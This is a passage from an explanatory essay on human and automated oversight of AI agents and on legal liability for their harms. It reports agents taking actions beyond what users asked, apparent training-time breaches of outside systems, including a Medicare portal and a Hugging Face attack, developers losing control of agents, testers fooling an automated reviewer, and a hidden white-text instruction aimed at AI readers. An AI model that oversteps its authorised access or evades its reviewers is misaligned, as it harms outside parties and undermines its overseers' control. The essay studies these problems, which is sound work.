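Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. The largest figures come from the companies that sell these agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

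Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To measure their attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor show one clearly dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers during a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

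Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own code, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer protecting her employer's customer database would probably do better. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes were the same throughout.

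People did much better than Anthropic's testers in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. They may have done better because they saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

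Other participants set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Setting the rules may have made them less wary, but Yan compared whole designs and could not isolate the cause.

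Those 133 approvals would be hard to interpret as evidence in a dispute. The log would record that the user had authorised each action, even though the agent had proposed something nobody had asked for. Some users may have wanted the action, as a traveller might if the agent offered to ring the airport about her flight. Other approvals may have been reflexive, since the people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on all 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each.

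Experienced users tend to stop approving individual steps. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have changed from a gate to a switch, because they can stop the agent's next action but can't prevent the one that made them step in.

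Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a coding agent stopped asking about a type of command because a user had accepted it thirty times, it might be relying on approvals she gave only because she was tired.

### What developers put in place of the prompts

In April 2026 OpenAI described a replacement for the human approver in Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an area with restricted access to the rest of the computer and the internet. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second AI agent approves or rejects the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval,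 but they went to the reviewing agent instead, which approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Anthropic made a similar check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from 14 August, and in October it announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Before the change, by the company's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

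OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of actions, more than the 97% that Anthropic cites as a sign that people aren't paying attention. An approval rate alone is little help in judging an automated reviewer, just as it was little help in judging the Spanish police officers who used Viogén. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases from inside the company. These figures again come from the developers themselves, and the tests were too different to rank the two products.

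Both companies acknowledge that automated review has limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the automated reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic concedes that its automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Replacing approval prompts with automated review shifts control from the user to the developer, whose software now decides whether a command runs. The software largely applies criteria the developer wrote, although the user or her employer can change some settings or turn it off. If it lets through a command that deletes a customer's records, nobody can accuse the user of approving the command carelessly, because nobody asked her. A developer that offers automated supervision as a reason to leave an agent running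 has a duty to supervise well, as OpenAI does with the classifiers in its Pentagon deal. The user remains responsible for the goal she set and the access she gave the agent.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi oppose treating human supervision as something to add once an agent is finished, and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers cannot test in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to watch it at work. Usually this is the user, who is also trying to do her own job. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve them without much thought. She also gets less practice at the work and becomes less able to recognise a mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne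 Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when she has to take over.

Mitchell and colleagues describe another danger, specific to systems that learn from their users. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next model on them, that model may produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mistakes would then be even harder for its supervisors to catch.

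The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers supports the claim that attention fades within a session, but showing a lasting loss of skill would require following the same people for months. Mitchell and colleagues cite reduced brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call this initial evidence, and writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. The increase in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some people learn to supervise differently, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not show that it has made any particular model harder to supervise.

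They consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. This shows that supervising an agent is harder than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it with suitable help.

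Mitchell and colleagues mostly propose ways for organisations to help reviewers. An organisation could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, an order similar to the one that reduced overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. It could also plant known errors, as the ICO suggests, rotate staff, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

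Automated review reduces reviewers' fatigue but may leave them with even less practice. A programmer who sees three actions out of 10,000 gets little experience of ordinary ones, and those three may be the hardest to judge. She might do better to review the agent's plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. The plan rejections suggest that people read the plans, though many of these rejections may concern taste or design rather than safety.

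### Who answered for agents in 2026

In the best-known incidents of 2026, agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These agents were being trained or tested, so the cases are better evidence of how responsibility is assigned than of how often agents go wrong for ordinary customers.

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training incidents, and notified the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The notice came 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. The company said the model had not accessed personal health records.

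OpenAI both built and ran the model. The model received its task inside OpenAI's own training and evaluation environment, according to *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, from the Portuguese outlet Dinheiro Vivo. There was no customer, outside host or human reviewer to share the blame.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and apologised. Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, but had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to settle with technical counterparts, KBC reported in *OpenAI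 admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and notifies affected parties immediately. The company had reported a later incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

The hearing met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. The company explained itself, members of parliament questioned it, and the committee's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". Consequences are also possible, since the government is considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law and whether to make reporting such breaches mandatory, which OpenAI supports. But Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, so a less candid developer might have escaped the hearing.

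The case also shows a weakness in relying on records reviewed after the fact. OpenAI presumably had the evidence from June but did not find the breach until August. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Responsibility is harder to divide when one company develops a model and another tests it. Anthropic, for instance, commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test its models' resistance to malicious instructions. If an agent harmed an outsider during such a test, the contractor might have controlled the agent's internet access, while the developer would have known more about the model's tendencies. The contractor would be at fault if it had left open a connection it had agreed to close. The developer would share the fault if it had not warned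 the contractor about dangerous behaviour it knew of, or had never checked the test arrangements. The injured outsider would probably have no contract with either company and might not know which one to approach.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

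On 16 November California sued OpenAI, mainly over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the three people who wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* work there. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

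OpenAI can be responsible for an attack it did not direct, just as a man who lets his dog loose in a playground can be responsible for what the dog does. The argument that the agents acted by themselves is also weak in California, which has a statute against using an AI's autonomy as a defence. OpenAI's admissions may help the state's case. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company has acknowledged that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

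The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they should not have. That might be a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

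California claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. The suit names two OpenAI organisations and no engineer or executive, though it leaves room to add defendants. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California is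 asking a judge to order the company to change its practices.

In a letter to California's governor in October, OpenAI supported requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A shutdown control would have done little to protect Medicare in June, because OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August. An auditor with access to the training records might have found the breach sooner, and would not have had to wait for OpenAI to decide when to tell the Australian government.

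## Who is held liable or punished after harm

OpenAI built and ran the model that entered the Medicare portal, so nobody had to work out which company should be held responsible. When several companies share a system, an injured person has to find a legal rule that makes one of them liable for its output. Courts and legislatures have mostly relied on old rules about negligence, agency and defective goods.

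### The company that uses the tool

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights, applied, and then learned from staff that the airline did not give the discount retroactively. The chatbot's answer had linked to another page on the website with the correct rule.

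In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was reliable and another was not. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

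Moffatt did not need to find out who had built the chatbot, and Rivers could decide the case even though Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked. Not needing this information is the main advantage of suing the deployer, a company the customer has already dealt with.

The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts. It depended on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never submitted the relevant ones. The case would have been harder to decide if the airline had produced a clear term limiting its liability.

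### The supplier as its customer's agent

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies hiring software, instead of the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer rejected him. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and a company can be an agent if an employer has delegated part of its usual work to that company.

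In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the claim against Workday to proceed. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, she relied on the allegation that Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Another firm, Seyfarth, explains that she contrasted the software with a spreadsheet or an email program, to which nobody has delegated any responsibility. According to the legal research service Midpage, she dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. The surviving federal claims allege "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it.

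Workday's defence depends on what its customers' staff do. The company told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its tools have human oversight "at their core". Workday is less like an agent if recruiters read the applications that the software ranks low. But if they see only the top twenty of a thousand names, the software has in practice rejected the other 980. The EU's highest court faced a similar issue in the SCHUFA case, where a credit score had almost determined the lender's decision.

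In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could also apply, even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran its screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening. The applicants would therefore not have to prove each employer's liability first.

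The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. They argue that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin not to allow a group lawsuit and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age-discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features itself, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the 15,000.

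Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison proves little without rates, since most applications end in rejection or silence. But it does show how hard it will be for applicants to prove that the software harmed them, especially since the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages.

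Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. If Lin refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, many of them could not afford to continue alone, and others may never learn that software screened them. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that experts give this as one reason there have been so few such cases.

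### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Legislators were acting in advance, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Its *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cited Air Canada's failed attempt. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of an ordinary claim. Business groups feared that judges would also exclude evidence about how an AI had behaved. An amendment in September 2025 addressed this concern, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

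These exceptions leave companies many possible defenses. If the man who lost his benefit lived in California and sued the developer, the developer could not argue that the model had acted by itself. It could still argue that it could not have foreseen the model's use on benefit claims, or that the integrator had set the threshold for a "stop" carelessly. The integrator could reply that the developer had changed the model without warning. The man would have to answer both companies without having seen either company's records.

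The ban also covers anyone who "used" the AI. If the man sued a clerk personally, the ban, read literally, would stop her from arguing that the software acted on its own. She could still show that nothing on her screen had made the mistake foreseeable.

### Defective products in the European Union

People injured by faulty software in the European Union will soon find it easier to claim against its maker. Since 1985, EU law has made producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. In 2024, the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

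The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also covers defects that a manufacturer introduces through an update after the sale. If a defective component made the whole product defective, the claimant can sue the component's maker too. That could include the developer of an AI model used in somebody else's product.

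A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. This could help someone who was injured by a hospital's diagnostic software and can't examine the model.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not allow claims for purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the man who lost his benefit or an applicant like Mobley.

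Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for this in December 2025. EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law, lists the measures each state has notified. A state's delay matters to claimants because a directive binds governments, not private companies. If a state missed the deadline, an injured person could ask the courts to interpret the old law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the loss, but could not rely on the directive directly against a manufacturer.

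In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume that a company's proven carelessness had caused the AI's output. The benefits claimant could have asked a court to use both powers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October.

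The withdrawal left these claims to the separate negligence laws of 27 countries. In a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued for going further than the abandoned proposal by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for high-risk AI. No such law has replaced the proposal.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the damage, and the reputation of the technology and its maker stays intact.

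Two fatal crashes are a useful test of the idea, because in each the driver was looking away while software did at least part of the driving.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

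The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had made the software wait one second before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

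The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash.

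The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel and one clear task, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash, so it was fair to hold her responsible. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she was distracted. The managers who made that decision and the decision to disable the emergency braking faced no charges. An operator can therefore be at fault and still receive some of the punishment that others deserved.

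### The jury's division of fault in the Tesla case

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

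The driver admitted he was wrong to be distracted, Fortune (2025) reported, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Angulo and the family then took their claims against Tesla to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, Insurance Journal (2026) reported, which left the driver with 67%. The jury concluded that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make the driver inattentive.

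| Part of the award against Tesla | Sum |
|---|---|
| Compensation to the Benavides estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

These sums come from Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury put the total loss at about $129 million, and the compensation covers only Tesla's third of it. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. With those added, Tesla has to pay more than five times its share of the compensation, even though the driver bore twice as much of the fault.

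Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, finding that the company had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). They asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

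The effect of such a limit would depend on whether the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total to roughly $170 million. Three times the full amount is far more than the jury awarded, so the limit would change nothing. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement sets the same ratio.

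In September the plaintiffs urged the court to keep the verdict, arguing that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By 9 November Tesla had answered that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in mid-November.

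The Miami verdict counts against the claim that the nearest human always absorbs the blame. The outcome differed from Tempe's partly because a civil jury can assign one party 33% of the fault, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. Settlement decisions also contributed. Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, and if it had accepted, no jury would have publicly assigned it a share of the fault. Uber settled, so the only trial court that considered individual blame for Herzberg's death was the one that sentenced Vasquez.

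### Why military cases are different

The family of someone killed in a military strike usually cannot use any of these civil routes. Their remaining options are criminal law, a claim by their own government, or a suit against the supplier, each of which has its own obstacle.

A commander can be guilty of crimes that troops committed. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires that a military commander had effective control over the troops, knew or in the circumstances should have known about their crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Other international tribunals asked whether the commander "had reason to know", which requires that he had information that should have alerted him. The United States has not joined the court, but its military manual recognises command responsibility.

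Commanders are rarely convicted for their subordinates' crimes, even when all the subordinates are human. In 2018 appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese leader whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They held that the trial judges had wrongly assessed which measures he could realistically have taken from another country.

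Software makes command responsibility harder to apply because the doctrine holds a commander liable for a subordinate's crime. A program cannot commit a war crime, since that requires a guilty state of mind. An officer who approved a strike in the honest belief that a school was a barracks may not have committed one either. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander cannot be held liable under the doctrine. A commander who ordered the use of a system he knew was unreliable could himself be guilty of a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove what he knew. The United Nations mission on the Minab strike concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, but it could not try anyone.

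A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone identifies a guilty soldier. But the injured usually need their own government to bring the claim. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability.

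Some of the families had also sued in American courts, but in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed their claims against the government and against companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air-defence system. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for many kinds of negligence, but excludes claims arising from the "combatant activities" of its forces in wartime. The court reasoned that the policy behind this exclusion also protected the companies, because a country in combat owes no duty of reasonable care to the people it directs force at, even if it attacks them by mistake.

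The other main protection comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A US Marine drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about but the government did not.

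The majority did not want juries to second-guess a government's trade-offs between safety and military effectiveness. The dissenters objected that Congress had never enacted such a protection. The majority's argument is weaker for a language model, because no official can approve a precise specification for behaviour that even the developer cannot fully predict. A supplier would have a better case over a feature the government specifically requested, such as a lower refusal rate.

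A contractor's protection from liability in combat zones has limits too. In *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026), the Supreme Court let a soldier wounded at an American base in Afghanistan pursue his claim against a contractor over conduct that the military had neither ordered nor authorised.

### How a harm can fall between the rules

Suppose a model gave the US military a list of forty coordinates, including those of a clinic that an old database still listed as a barracks. An officer approved the list, and the strike killed patients. Each party might be able to give the families a reason why it was not to blame.

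| Party | Why it might escape | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The government approved the specifications, the system met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of | Test results that it kept to itself |
| Reviewer | She had two minutes, and nothing that she could see cast doubt on the record | A warning on the screen that she ignored |
| Commander | No subordinate committed a crime, and nobody had told him that the records were out of date | A report of similar mistakes that he received and did nothing about |
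| US government | Its courts would dismiss a claim that arose from combat | A claim by the clinic's own government, or a voluntary payment |

Several people may have been at fault, so this is not quite the responsibility gap that philosophers describe. Someone failed to update the database, and someone else decided that two minutes per list was enough. But their mistakes may be too small or too remote from the strike for a criminal court, and the immunity rules block the civil claims in which a jury could have divided the fault among them.

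Each party's knowledge matters in every row. A commander who never asks for error reports is harder to convict under a test that requires him to have had alarming information. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test is better in this respect, since a commander can fail it by not asking. *Boyle* requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, so it gives a developer a reason to warn its customer but little reason to look for further problems.

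### How contracts move the cost

Companies use contracts to divide losses before a court does. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover another's losses from a particular kind of claim. A liability cap limits what a party has to pay, often to the fees it received over the previous year.

Suppose the benefits agency pays its integrator €300,000 a year, and the integrator pays the developer €40,000 a year for the model. Both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. If the faulty update costs the agency €1 million in appeals, compensation and staff time, the costs fall like this, assuming that each supplier pays up to its cap:

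- The agency recovers €300,000 and bears €700,000 itself.
- The integrator recovers €40,000 from the developer and bears €260,000.
- The developer bears €40,000.

Because the developer pays only 4% of the cost of a mistake it caused, it has less financial reason to test the next update. The developer can reply that it sells cheap access to thousands of customers and does not know what any of them will do with the answers, so unlimited liability would force it to charge far more or refuse to serve public agencies. A higher liability cap for mistakes that follow an unannounced update would partly address that objection, since the developer controls whether it announces an update.

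Many software suppliers require business customers to indemnify them against claims that result from the customer's own use of the product. The best-known indemnities that large AI developers offer customers cover copyright claims, so they would not help an agency that had wrongly stopped someone's payment. In US military procurement, the government can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous risks, so a supplier may be immune from some claims and indemnified against others.

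A contract between companies cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. The revised Product Liability Directive prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people. An indemnity also does not change the agency's duty to the claimant. Even if the integrator reimbursed the agency for the full €1 million, the agency's managers would still have to explain to the tribunal why they had stopped the man's payment.

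## What a review clause would need in order to work

A review clause is supposed to prevent a claimant from losing his payment, while liability caps and compensation matter once he has lost it. A contract that only requires "a trained officer" to approve each decision is unlikely to prevent that loss.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) lists conditions for human review. He gives each condition an indicator, a figure or record that shows whether an organisation meets that condition. The table adapts his list to the benefits office and adds protection for refusals and inspection by outsiders. Ghanem ran no experiment, so the evidence for each term has to come from elsewhere.

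| Term | Failure it addresses | What the agency would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on cases per clerk | She has no time to look | Review times and the length of the queue |
| Evidence from outside the software | She can check the recommendation only against itself | Which records she opened for each decision |
| Her own judgement first | She starts from the software's answer | How often she recorded a view first, and how often it differed |
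| Planted errors | Nobody knows how many mistakes she misses | The share she catches over time |
| Override rates compared with error rates | Approval has become automatic | Both rates, from separate sources |
| A tested halt | The software keeps repeating a known mistake | The time from order to halt in drills |
| Protection for refusals | She has doubts but approves | What happened to clerks who rejected often |
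| Logs open to an outsider | The agency vouches for itself | Records that an auditor can choose |
| A named senior official | Nobody answers for the conditions of review | A name, with the budget and power to change them |

### Enough time, and something to check against

The decision must allow more time than a competent reviewer needs. If it allows less, Ghanem argues, the case does not belong in an approval queue. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly proposes minimum "review budgets" for safety-critical decisions, and uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently.

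A minimum number of minutes per case is easy to fake, because a clerk can leave a file open while doing something else. A daily cap on cases is easier to verify. If a proper check takes ten minutes and a clerk has six hours a day for review, the cap is 36 files. The evidence that a cap would help is indirect. It comes from the experiments with clocks and from the test in *Counting the Bandages*, where the AI reviewer missed nothing on the lines it checked. That reviewer also checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common. Telling clerks the current error rate would take almost no effort, though people may not respond as the AI did.

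The clause also has to cover the cases that no person reviews. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these transcripts, and people review about 50 of them. An organisation that worked this way could keep to almost any cap while people saw hardly anything. In the benefits office, a payment should therefore continue until a clerk has reviewed the file.

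Even with enough time, a clerk can't check much if everything on her screen comes from the software. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a court case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated transcripts carried the name and signature of a transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies, and contacted the transcriber. They could not have learned this by reading the false transcript more carefully. In the benefits case, the clerk could check the man's address in the population register, but that would take time and require legal permission to look at more of his personal data.

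The clerk should also be able to see what the software read. In another case Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid white text on a white background in his court filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The court was not using AI, so the trick failed. A clerk would miss the same trick in a letter a claimant uploaded unless her screen showed the text as the software received it.

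A second reader does not always add independent evidence. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that human arbitration can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not make the same error. For example, two clerks who rely on the same outdated address will make the same mistake.

### A judgement recorded before the recommendation

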